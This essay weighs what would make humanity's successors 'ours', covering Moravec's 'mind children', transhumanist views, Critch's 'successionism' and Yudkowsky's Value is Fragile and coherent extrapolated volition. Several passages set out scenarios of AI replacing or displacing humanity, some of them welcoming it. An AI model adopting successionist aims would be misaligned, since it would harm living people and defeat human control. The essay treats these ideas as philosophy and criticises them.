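# Shared values or shared lineage: what would make humanity's successors ours

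## What it means for a successor to be ours

Humans today have more influence over what happens on Earth than any other species, and one day they may lose it or pass it on. Their distant descendants may evolve into another species, people may copy their minds onto computers, or artificial intelligence (AI) may end up making the decisions that people make now. Whoever then takes humanity's place in shaping the future is humanity's successor. Most people would see some successors as a continuation of humanity and others as strangers who had replaced it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what distinguishes the two, and most of their answers rest on one of three criteria.

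Under the *value criterion*, successors are ours if they hold and extend our values, whatever their body or origin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, judges successors this way.

Under the *lineage criterion*, successors are ours if they descend from us. The clearest form of descent is birth, but someone who gradually replaced her body with machinery would also qualify, because what she became would still have come from a human life. On some versions of the criterion, cultural descent is enough, so machines raised on human knowledge would qualify too. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children".

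Under the *kind criterion*, successors are ours only if they are human. A person can accept this criterion without thinking that being human is sufficient.

In ordinary life nobody has to choose between these criteria, because a couple's children are human, descend from their parents and usually pick up much of their outlook. In stranger cases, a successor could meet some of the criteria but not others.

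### Four imagined futures

Suppose that one of these groups inherits the future:

- (a) Repellent humans. They are biological humans like us, but we would find their values repellent. Perhaps they keep slaves and enjoy cruelty.
- (b) Like-minded AIs. People built them from scratch, copying nobody's brain, and they share our values.
- (c) Drifted uploads. An upload is a human mind that someone has transferred from a brain to a computer. These began as ordinary people, and over a long time their values have moved very far from ours.
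- (d) Alien AIs. People built them from scratch too, but they pursue ends in which we would see no point.

| Future | Value criterion | Lineage criterion | Kind criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Repellent humans | Not ours | Ours, by birth | Ours, if being human is enough |
| (b) Like-minded AIs | Ours | Ours only if culture counts as descent | Not ours |
| (c) Drifted uploads | Not ours, unless the drift counts as extending our values | Ours, by transformation | Depends on whether an upload is human |
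| (d) Alien AIs | Not ours | Ours only if culture counts as descent | Not ours |

The value and kind criteria conflict over the repellent humans and the like-minded AIs, so those two futures best test which criterion a person holds. A machine could descend from human culture, learning everything it knows from human writing, and still come to want something that no human wants. Anyone who thinks cultural descent is enough must therefore accept the alien AIs as ours along with the like-minded ones, or add a condition that the machines have kept human values, which reintroduces the value criterion.

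In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça seriously propose a future close to the one with like-minded AIs. They imagine that Earth has become uninhabitable for carbon-based life, and that silicon successors with human-like cognition and orientation take our place. They set uploading aside as too difficult and instead suggest AI systems that have as much knowledge as possible and that people have instructed to behave in typically human ways.

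Whatever the drifted uploads value, their existence may not count as human survival. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes human survival as its goal partly because people can agree on it more easily than on what benefits humanity. But it concedes that survival is unclear too, since people could debate whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations of humans were still running.

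Most people apply more than one criterion at once. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, records four speakers who argued that machines can carry "Earth-origin life and human legacy" beyond Earth. The phrase combines descent, in "Earth-origin life", with something closer to values, in "human legacy". In another argument from the study, AI-led missions place human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule, which preserves something of both without settling which one matters.

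Philosophers combine the criteria more deliberately. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason, and a world where every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in both cases, but she concludes that humanity does not. She also concludes that humanity ends if uploads or AIs replace us, even if they can do everything humans do.

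### Who "us" refers to

People who warn that AI may kill us all rarely explain who "us" is. Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, argues that the warning needs an account of what we are, and compares two. Animalists think each of us is a human organism, while supporters of the psychological approach think each of us is a mind or self. The organism and the mind usually continue together, but they don't have to. If machines keep a body alive after its memory and experience have gone for good, the organism survives without the mind. Many people also feel that if a surgeon moved their brain into another body, they would go with it.

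Writers on existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold) tend to want a definition of "us" that includes our evolved descendants but excludes dangerous AI. Sauchelli tries to provide one with the category H, which covers members of *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organisms properly related to our species. The relation could include culture as well as ancestry, so a new species that still understood our art and spoke some of our languages would qualify.

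H fits neither account well. On most versions of the psychological approach, we merely happen to be H, and if uploading works, we could lose that property and continue to exist. An animalist could rewrite the theory around H, but this has an odd result. If the environment collapsed and people survived by gradually replacing everything except their nervous systems with artificial parts, the animalist would have to call this extinction, even if the procedure went perfectly. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would not, and suggests that the psychological approach would suit them better.

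That choice may commit us to counting some AIs among us. If the mental states that matter require living tissue, an ordinary computer cannot be one of us. But functionalism holds, roughly, that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than by what it is made of. If that is true, an AI with the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity might be one of us, and a world in which only such AIs remained would not automatically be one in which we had died out. Sauchelli doubts that today's AI systems qualify, mainly because it is unclear whether the laws of nature allow our sort of consciousness in digital form.

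Sauchelli's view differs from the value criterion because he starts from what we are and considers what we care about only indirectly. An alien AI with consciousness, memories and long-term plans could pass the functionalist test as easily as one that shares our values, unless moral character is among the mental states that make us who we are.

Other writers settle the matter by defining "humanity", though they define it differently. Nick Bostrom, as Finneron-Burns reports, takes it to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord would also include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligent AI could kill every member of our species and take over without causing "human extinction", since the AI is intelligent and comes from Earth.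 Two people can therefore agree that humanity must avoid extinction while one is trying to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it.

### What holding and extending values could mean

The value criterion has an ambiguity of its own, and the drifted uploads expose it.

On the simplest reading, successors hold our values if they care about the same things we do, such as family, fairness, beauty and the relief of pain. This is comparatively easy to check, but it leaves little room for moral change. Many respectable people in 1700 accepted slavery, and judged by their values, present-day humans would not qualify as their successors.

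On a looser reading, successors share our values if they have the same concerns in a more developed form. Someone in 1700 who hated to see a neighbour suffer had a concern that later generations extended to strangers and animals. The result might have surprised that person, but it is easy to see how the earlier concern led to it.

On the loosest reading, successors share our values if they revise their concerns the way we do. People change their minds by arguing, noticing their own inconsistencies, and listening to those their habits hurt. Successors who kept doing this would be extending our values even if they ended up with concerns we cannot now imagine.

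Whether the drifted uploads are ours depends partly on how they drifted. Value drift is any change in what people or their successors value over generations. If the uploads reached their new values through argument, they count as ours on the loosest reading. If copying errors caused the change, or competition in which the more ruthless copies multiplied, they probably don't count as ours on any of the three readings. The like-minded AIs can also fall short. If their makers fixed their values so firmly that they could never reconsider them, they would share our list of values exactly but lack our way of improving it.

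Someone building successors would have to decide which of our characteristics to pass on. *Human Extinction and AI* considers this question for humanoid robots that learn our salient characteristics by imitation. One suggestion in the paper is to use an algorithm to choose.

Holding values is also different from looking after what people with those values made. In a case from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *Rethinking the Value of Humanity*, invading aliens are about to end our species but guarantee to preserve its best accomplishments. This might console us somewhat, but the aliens could keep every painting in perfect condition without caring about painting. In a contrasting case from the philosopher Johann Frick, which Finneron-Burns discusses, each human generation starts from scratch without knowing that the last ever existed. Those people might well care about much the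 same things as we do, simply because they are human, but they could not continue anything we had started.

### Ours, good, and permissible

A being could have our values without having good values, and the reverse is also possible. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes values for AI systems based on what humans need in order to continue as a species. It calls the theory anthropocentric and acknowledges that every other species has its own values, typically to survive and reproduce. An AI that adopted the human set would have our values, but that alone would not make them good. Humans have also valued conquest and revenge, so a successor could share many of our historical values and still be dreadful. A mind that was kind, just and curious but had no use for music, food, romance or children might have good values, but few people would call them ours.

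How much the two overlap depends on what goodness is. If good values are simply those humans would endorse after enough reflection, then a fully developed version of our values should be good, but if goodness does not depend on human attitudes, it might not be.

This is one reason to keep three questions separate: whether the successor is ours, whether its future would be good, and whether anyone may displace living people to bring that future about. Answering one does not settle the others. The repellent humans are ours by birth, but their future could be terrible. The like-minded AIs might be ours by the value criterion and run an excellent civilisation even if they had first murdered everyone on Earth.

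Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but people disagree about the state. Some, including Torres, think extinction is bad only because of the process, so if everyone freely chose to have no children, nothing bad would have happened. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the same choice "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of all the happiness that would never exist. A third group thinks the world would be better without us, though most of them still condemn killing anyone to bring that about. The question about displacement mainly concerns the process, and it covers more than extinction, since people can lose control of their future and go on living.

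Consent matters a great deal to whether a successor is ours. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay hostile to the idea of AI replacing us, complains that the idea's supporters seldom ask who has the right to decide, or whether replacement should go ahead if people now alive refuse. It allows that some wiser future humanity might choose a handover, giving AI lasting control of humanity's future. It objects largely to who would decide, and how, if a handover happened soon.

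Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is usually credited with the word "successionism". In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he introduced it "for lack of a better term" as "the acceptance of machines as a successor species replacing humanity". He meant foreseeing that the machines will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepting it. He guessed, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues rather than a survey, that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt comfortable with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Others have since used the word more loosely, for the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts among "AI successionists" people who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction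 but are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. A successionist in this looser sense can welcome AI successors and still think it wrong to push anyone aside for them.

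## Moravec's robot children and the transhumanist origins of the idea

The idea that machines might be humanity's descendants is much older than the word "successionism". Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace speculation about evolving machines back some 150 years. The version that shaped the present debate comes from Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a "postbiological" world in which our "artificial progeny" would push the human race aside, and he welcomed it because he thought the machines really would be our children.

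### Two kinds of heredity

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec wrote that human beings have two forms of heredity. Biological heredity passes from parents to children through DNA, while cultural heredity passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. A child who learns to read from a neighbour has inherited something from the neighbour, even if the two share no recent ancestor.

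He then argues that culture has become a faster way than genes to pass on information. In *After Life* (1989), an essay adapted from the book, he describes our DNA as a tape of about a billion bits, compiled over billions of years as evolution discarded many failures and copied a few successes. Learning is quicker because nobody has to grow a new body to benefit from a new experience. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and printing let them do it faster. In his view, technical society was rediscovering in years what biological evolution had taken millions of years to find, and culture already made up by far the larger part of the information in us.

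So far, culture has needed human brains to carry it. Moravec expected intelligent robots to end this dependence. He estimated that a human retina does the work of a billion computer instructions a second, and a whole brain perhaps 10,000 times as much. Computing power had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a personal computer to match a brain by about 2030. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", in which DNA would "find itself out of a job". The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had used the phrase "genetic takeover" for his theory that the first living things had mineral genes, which DNA later displaced.

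Moravec concludes that machines raised on our culture would be our offspring, "the children of our minds". Libraries would keep a record of our biological heritage, but it would matter much less. The economist Robin Hanson later used the phrase "mind children" in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), crediting Moravec and Minsky.

So far the argument relies on the lineage criterion, with culture counting as descent. But in the same passage Moravec describes the machines as "sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values", which doesn't follow from his claims about heredity. Being shaped by someone's values is also different from holding them. A guard dog's training reflects its owner's concern for property, but the dog does not care about property. In *Robot* (1998), Moravec claimed more strongly that the machines would "share our goals and values", although in the 1991 essay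 he had predicted that robots would slowly develop "purposes of their own".

He also left open whether succession was the right word. He wrote that when robots could reason like humans, humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view".

### A person as a pattern

In *Mind Children*, Moravec also argues that a person is the pattern and process going on in their head and body: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He rejects what he calls the body-identity position, which holds that a person survives only if the stuff of their body continues. Our bodies, he points out, replace their atoms over a lifetime anyway.

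He illustrates this in *After Life* with an imaginary operation. A robot surgeon opens the skull of an awake patient, scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The program takes over that layer's work while the patient holds down a button, which they press until they are sure they feel no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and starts on the next. In the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body while the old one dies.

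If Moravec is right about this, what matters in us is information, as in culture, and we lose nothing essential by giving up biology. Anyone who doesn't want to be left behind by the robots can join them. But a robot that engineers have built from scratch doesn't continue any person's pattern, so if Moravec's robot children are ours, it must be for some other reason.

Many people doubt that the patient survives. A program can run on two computers at once, and Moravec readily accepts that there could then be two or more of you. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* he dismisses the worry that a quick scan would only make a copy, which he attributes to our habit of identifying a person with an "irreplaceable piece of meat". The philosopher Mark Walker concedes more in *Personal Identity and Uploading*. He accepts that uploading loses the individual, or token, but argues that it saves the type,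 which may be worth the loss. Similarly, a new printing of a novel preserves the novel but not your grandmother's copy. A critic in The New Atlantis thinks believers in uploading have brought back the soul, and compares their hope of moving it into a machine to a voodoo priest trapping a soul in a doll.

Even if the operation works, the pattern may not last. Moravec expects an uploaded person who thinks a thousand times faster to tinker with their own mind, first suppressing boredom and then enlarging their memory. They would also exchange memories and skills with others, until "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". In 1993 he wrote that a mind without a body could "in no sense be considered any longer human". Filiss, in *Uploading*, quotes this as if it refuted the pattern theory, but it doesn't quite, since a person might stop being human and still be the same person. The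 exchanged memories are a harder problem for Moravec, because it is unclear whose process they preserve.

### What the successors should inherit

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that a brain transplant would not save you, because you would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity". He thought the knowledge needed surprisingly little storage space. Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, had reviewed experiments on memory and found that people learn and retain no more than about two bits a second. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would take in about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Minsky expected us to become machines by replacing our brains part by part. He saw little sense in asking whether machines would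 replace us, since the question divides the future into "us" and "them".

Minsky concludes that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He argues that we owe our minds to every creature that lived and died in the course of evolution, and should see that their work does not go to waste. That is a reason to have heirs, but it leaves open what they should be like. Minsky asks what mind-children should know, how many we should make and "who should decide their attributes", but doesn't answer. He doesn't ask that they share our values, and he may not have wanted them to, since he thought no popular ethical system could cope even with the problems we already had. His scientist friends wanted to live centuries longer, but when he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to think that human lives were already too long, which worried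 him.

By then Moravec had readers among transhumanists, who want humans to use technology to overcome their biological limits. Max More led a branch of transhumanism called extropianism, after "extropy", his word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) calls humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" and includes *Mind Children* among the first ten books on its reading list.

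More mainly wants a person's personality to survive, and in an earlier version of the principles he looks forward to its "migration" from biological bodies into better ones. He is much less attached to our present values. He expects Extropians to choose their values by reflection and to rise above evolved urges towards hostility and domination. A posthuman (someone with abilities far beyond those of present humans) could therefore drop many ordinary human concerns and still count as a success, so long as they chose the change. But More rejects coercion, and his 1990 definition of transhumanism, repeated in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, requires "life-promoting principles and values" to guide the change. Such posthumans would be ours mostly on the loosest reading of the value criterion, because they would keep revising their concerns as thoughtful people do now.

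Nick Bostrom's essay "Transhumanist Values" (2005) deals with values most directly. He suggests that we may be as badly placed to imagine posthuman life as chimpanzees are to imagine ours, and that some of the best ways of living may be beyond our reach. Bostrom denies that pursuing them would mean giving up our values for better ones. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, provided you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. Someone who has never heard music may already value it in this sense. Posthuman values could likewise be values we already have but do not yet understand.

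This gives the value criterion room for enormous change but makes it hard to apply. We cannot become perfectly acquainted with a posthuman's concerns before deciding whether to create one. If successors later told us that we would have agreed with them had we understood, we would have no good way to check.

### Changing people or building new minds

There are two ways to create posthumans, and Moravec wanted both. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 interview for *Wired*, Moravec says that "we can change ourselves" and also build "robot children".

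Changing existing people keeps the lineage intact. Bostrom thinks that adding abilities threatens a person's identity less than taking them away, and notes that education can transform someone's intellectual life without ending the person. But a long series of attractive changes may leave people with values far from those they started with. Moravec imagines an uploaded patient who thinks 10,000 times faster, so that a friend's sentence seems to take hours. The patient grows impatient, and the friends soon complain that the patient has become more like the machines than like the human they once knew. Moravec responds, "That's life." Enough such changes could produce the drifted uploads from the four imagined futures.

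No existing person survives in a newly built mind, so something else has to connect such successors to us. For Moravec, that connection is culture. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a 2024 commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal, considers AIs that inherit our better qualities. It treats this separately from the case where we ourselves survive as AIs, which would be a "benign" extinction because humanity would disappear but the individuals would not. The commentary raises the problem of consciousness in both cases. Few of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even one with an extraordinary gift for chess or the piano, and a world of unconscious successors might have little value however much of our culture they kept. Moravec was less troubled by this. According to Platt, he thought that if a robot claimed to be conscious and seemed conscious, nobody could prove that it wasn't.

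Moravec also expected the two kinds of posthuman to become hard to tell apart. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), people who want to exceed human limits must give up their legal status as humans and leave Earth. They receive a payment to start them off. In space they meet fully automated companies whose parent firms have failed. He calls both groups "Exes". They trade designs and rebuild themselves until their origins hardly show. The ex-companies begin with human laws built in, whereas the ex-humans are free of mandatory law, so the Exes with no human ancestors might at first follow human rules more closely than those who were once people.

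The transhumanists also differed over what should happen to everyone else. In 1991 Moravec pictured Earth as a kind of nature preserve for humans while machines spread through space. By 1995 he expected the machines to return and take the planet, and told Platt, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." He still refused to call this extinction, arguing that a new generation of children does not make the adults extinct. The comparison is weak, because parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, while Moravec's humans would die because the machines took the Earth. When Platt asked about people who didn't want this, Moravec said they would get used to it and would be free not to buy the robots. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

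Bostrom rejects such an outcome. He imagines someone painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with six billion very similar people, and says we should strongly resist this because "human beings are not disposable". For the same reason, he wants as many living people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman, and he puts avoiding existential catastrophe ahead of every other transhumanist aim. But he allows that we might prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile.

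### Does a culture pass on its values?

Moravec's robots would certainly learn from us, but they might not come to care about what we care about. Cultural descent would give us heirs who share our goals only if they did.

There is a decent case that robots raised in human culture would take on human values. A culture's stories, laws and jokes express its values, so it would be hard to master the culture without learning what its people love and fear. Moravec also describes ways to turn that knowledge into motives. His robots have conditioning programs that make them more likely to repeat actions that earn a "good" and less likely to repeat those that earn a "bad". In *After Life* he adds that a robot able to model other minds could treat signs of distress in them as trouble to avoid, and would learn to behave kindly. Later he proposes building the whole body of corporate law, including human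 rights, into the character of automated companies, which would also have to please human customers to survive.

Moravec sees reasons to expect decency even in space, where nobody enforces the law. An Ex cannot foresee all the results of redesigning itself, so it will tend to keep principles that have worked for a long time. It will also live for a very long time among billions of others who remember how it has behaved, so cheats will struggle to find partners. J. Storrs Hall, another writer on AI, is more hopeful still. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he argues that humans have become better by becoming smarter, and that the "children of our minds" will grow better and wiser than us.

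A machine could understand human values without holding them, just as a confidence trickster may know exactly what his victims hope for without sharing their hopes. Human children absorb values from the people around them partly because evolution has given them sympathy and a need for affection, and a machine has neither unless someone builds them in. The biologists Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson argued in 1981 that genes keep culture on a leash by shaping the minds that learn it. If they were right, Moravec's genetic takeover would remove this constraint, which has helped keep human values recognisably human.

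Cultures also hand down things we would rather not pass on. Noema's *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?* presents AIs as our progeny, who reflect our hates and prejudices as well as our loves and generosity. It then asks how we can teach them the right values, so that they venerate us rather than slay us. That teaching would be unnecessary if being our progeny were enough to give them those values.

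Today's language models are closer to Moravec's picture than any robot of his time, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. After that training alone, a model can continue a bigot's speech as readily as a saint's. Developers then train it further to behave as they want, which suggests that they do not trust culture alone to produce that behavior.

Moravec didn't rely on culture alone either. People must design the conditioning programs and built-in laws, and they are designing servants. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* he has few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers can make a robot that enjoys it. Most parents would not want to hand on happiness in bondage as a value. Once the machines reach space and start rewriting themselves, the built-in laws matter less and less, and Darwinian selection becomes "the final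 arbiter". Reputation might keep the Exes honest with one another, but it gives them much less reason to be kind to humans, who would have little to offer in trade.

Platt suggested to Moravec that the arrangement seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. "Everything will depend on the way in which we create it." His answer is hard to reconcile with his argument from heredity, in which the machines share our goals simply because they grow up among us. Learning our culture might be enough to make them our descendants, but if we also want them to hold our values, somebody has to work out how to instil those values and make them last.

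### Mind children in Silicon Valley

The idea has since come back into fashion among some people who build AI. Laura Spinney's Guardian article *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a dinner party held a few months earlier in Silicon Valley, where all the guests worked in AI. A European AI researcher who was there recalled the host marvelling that they were "the last generation of humans who will need to think about procreating biologically", because people could now upload their consciousnesses instead.

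This is one guest's paraphrase of one host's remark, so it doesn't show how many people in the industry agree. It also conflates uploading, which Moravec offered to individuals who wanted to live on, with robots, which he presented as the next generation. Uploading preserves someone who already exists, so if the host's guests only uploaded themselves, they might live for a very long time but would have no children, biological or otherwise.

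## Yudkowsky's test of whether a successor carries human values

Moravec needed somebody to work out how to give machines human values, but nobody has to if intelligence brings good values with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky believed something like this at sixteen, when he thought he only had to build a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he calls this a "huge philosophical blunder" and recalls that he didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He later helped found the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems' goals and conduct fit what humans intend or value.

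He gave up that belief without becoming a defender of biology. As a child he read science fiction in which bigots enslave aliens and thinking machines for being different, while the heroes understand that a mind can be valuable without being like ours. He still agrees with the heroes, but he no longer expects a machine to have anything valuable in it unless somebody puts it there.

### How a future could turn out empty

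Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile* on 29 January 2009. He warned readers that a full defence would draw on three quarters of his earlier blog posts, so the essay gives his conclusion and only some of the reasons for it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. What a mind is made of does not matter. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share.
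2. Human values have many parts. People care about love, freedom, fairness, fun, discovery and much else, and no simple principle produces the whole list.
3. Losing just one part can empty the future of worth, even if everything else survives.
4. Intelligence does not bring those values with it. A clever machine that wants only paperclips will be good at making paperclips, and it has no reason to wish that it wanted something else.
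5. An AI built without human values is therefore no heir. Unless the future is the work of minds with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", it will contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are the standards we use to revise our morals.)

Robin Hanson, who counts AIs as our descendants whatever they value, rejects the conclusion.

Yudkowsky had already put the claim that human values have many parts into rough mathematical form in 2004. Suppose that what humans want is a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + ..., with one term for each of our hundreds of drives. Programmers try to teach an AI ten moral principles. If they do very well, it ends up with V₁ to V₁₀, which are rough copies of the first ten terms. It will conflict with us wherever a copy is slightly wrong, and it will give no weight to U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. He mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which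 robots protect people from pain and danger but disregard their liberty. He admits that human psychology doesn't follow a formula like this.

A sum also doesn't show that one omission could be fatal. An AI that leaves out one term and satisfies the other 244 might still reach a high total. For a single loss to ruin everything, some values must combine more like multiplication, so that a zero in one wipes out the rest. Yudkowsky's 2009 examples are of this kind.

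In the best known of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has almost everything humans value except boredom. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI scores evenings by how much people value them, giving 10 to a dinner with old friends, 9 to a concert and 8 to a walk by the sea. People tire of things, so each repeat of an evening is worth half as much as the time before. After one dinner, a second would be worth only 5, so the AI would choose the concert next, and then the walk. Before long all three would lose their appeal and the AI would have to look for something new. A thousand dinners in a row would be worth less than 20 in total. Without boredom, each dinner would still be worth 10, so the AI would choose the same dinner every night.

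Without boredom, but with everything else unchanged, the thousandth dinner scores 10, just like the first, so a thousand dinners are worth 10,000, more than any mixture. The AI will find the best experience it can and repeat it forever. Nobody in that future would complain, because they wouldn't mind the repetition either. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might even approve. The example is aimed at people who think a good life also involves learning and change, which is probably most of us.

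In another of Yudkowsky's cases, people feel that they have made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but none of it has happened. In yet another, a machine makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. He isn't sure that such a machine is possible.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one loss could be fatal, not that every loss would be. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would least like the future to lose. He adds that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few things, "we might even want to be friends". So he does not seem to value descent for its own sake. He insists on "inheritance" because he thinks these values are very unlikely to arise in an AI any other way.

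### Would a machine get bored anyway?

Critics have replied that any intelligent machine would need something like boredom. An agent that keeps doing the same thing gets stuck, and one that has to do science or build spaceships must try new approaches. Competition would strengthen this need, since a mind that stopped learning would lose to rivals that kept learning. Among animals, the species that suffer from boredom tend to be those that depend on learning, such as parrots and dogs.

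Yudkowsky argues that an AI would explore only as long as exploring helped it find a better option. A gold-mining machine might survey a whole mountain range with what looks like curiosity, then dig at the best site for a million years. People, by contrast, want some novelty even when they already know what they like best.

The point about competition is harder for Yudkowsky to answer, because his example assumes a single AI with no rivals. If many AIs had to keep adapting to one another, they might stay curious indefinitely. But they would be curious because it helped them compete. Sympathy is also on his short list, and kindness to humans might not help them compete, as with Moravec's Exes.

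Yudkowsky's argument rests entirely on thought experiments, and he wrote it with an AI in mind that pursues a fixed goal as hard as it can. Today's language models learn from human writing that people hate monotony, so their makers are less likely to leave boredom out by accident. But a model could know that people hate monotony without hating it itself.

### What we would want if we knew more

If successors must extend our values, we need to know what extending them involves. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay contains the most detailed proposal from the early years of alignment, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

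He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred wants in the deeper sense, which is box B. CEV would have an AI work out the volition of humanity as a whole, by estimating what people would want under four conditions:

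- They know more. Fred, for example, knows where the diamond is.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also sincerely wants to become a person who hates nobody. The AI should not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.
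- They have "grown up farther together". The AI has to consider how people would influence one another, and not what each would become alone in a padded cell.

The AI then acts only where the resulting wishes agree strongly enough. A strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

The third condition is where CEV differs most from preserving what people value now. Yudkowsky distinguishes the "human", which is what we are, from the "humane", which is what we wish we were. Humans have always had some taste for cruelty, but that would not make the repellent humans among the four imagined futures worthy heirs. Yudkowsky also does not want the values of 2004 to last forever. He expects our descendants to look back on some ordinary practice of ours as we look back on slavery, and he wants the AI to identify that practice in advance. CEV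 is therefore closest to the loosest reading of the value criterion, on which successors are ours if they revise their concerns the way we do.

Bostrom's account of posthuman values left us with no good way to check a claim that we would agree with something if we understood it. Yudkowsky takes up this problem, using "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from. At short distance, you would agree with the wish as soon as somebody explained it. At medium distance, you would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

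Yudkowsky originally proposed that the wishes of our distant future selves should have much more power to prevent things than to bring them about. If those future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that mean nothing to us, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Within days he doubted whether this should be a rule from the start, because it might make the programmers' first design too hard to improve. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the AI to shut down rather than guess.

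Yudkowsky also considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. That would be a safeguard, but a cautious judge might reject a good future. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended and still recoil from marriages between black and white people. Yudkowsky thinks something in our future is bound to horrify us too, because things will get better.

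*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know how a mathematical game will end. The scientist's interests come from a long history that could have gone differently, and aren't simply what the hunter wanted all along. It is therefore not obvious which of the hunter's possible futures an AI should treat as his volition. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread", and wants the AI to leave options open where there is a lot of it.

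CEV is a way of choosing a future, and the AI that carries it out need not be humanity's heir. Yudkowsky thought of CEV as "emergency first aid", after which people would grow wise enough to decide by voting directly. They might replace the AI with something quite different. He liked that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god".

### What the standard definitions include

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord wrote the two best-known definitions of existential risk, and both leave room for heirs who are not human.

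In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He then explained that "humankind as a whole is imperiled", as though humankind and Earth-originating intelligent life were the same thing. In 2013 he referred instead to the "premature extinction" of such life, or the drastic and permanent destruction of "its potential for desirable future development".

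In Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, "Earth-originating" concerns only where the heirs come from, so it can cover an AI, as Torres pointed out. The word "desirable" brings in values. If the alien AIs among the four imagined futures took over, intelligent life from Earth would survive but lose its potential for desirable development, so this would still be an existential catastrophe. So would a future that belonged forever to the repellent humans, although our species would survive. The like-minded AIs could inherit everything without an existential catastrophe, provided their future was desirable, though Bostrom doesn't specify in the definition who judges that. Their takeover would apparently not count as one even if they had killed everyone first, so his objection to treating people as disposable has to come from outside the definition.

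Ord defines existential risk in terms of humanity's potential. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* quotes his note in *The Precipice* (2020) that extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents we "somehow give rise to". Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that are "responsive to moral reasons and moral ...". Finneron-Burns observes that Ord also writes that what is remarkable is "not the human" but "humanity", which suggests that he means more than members of a species.

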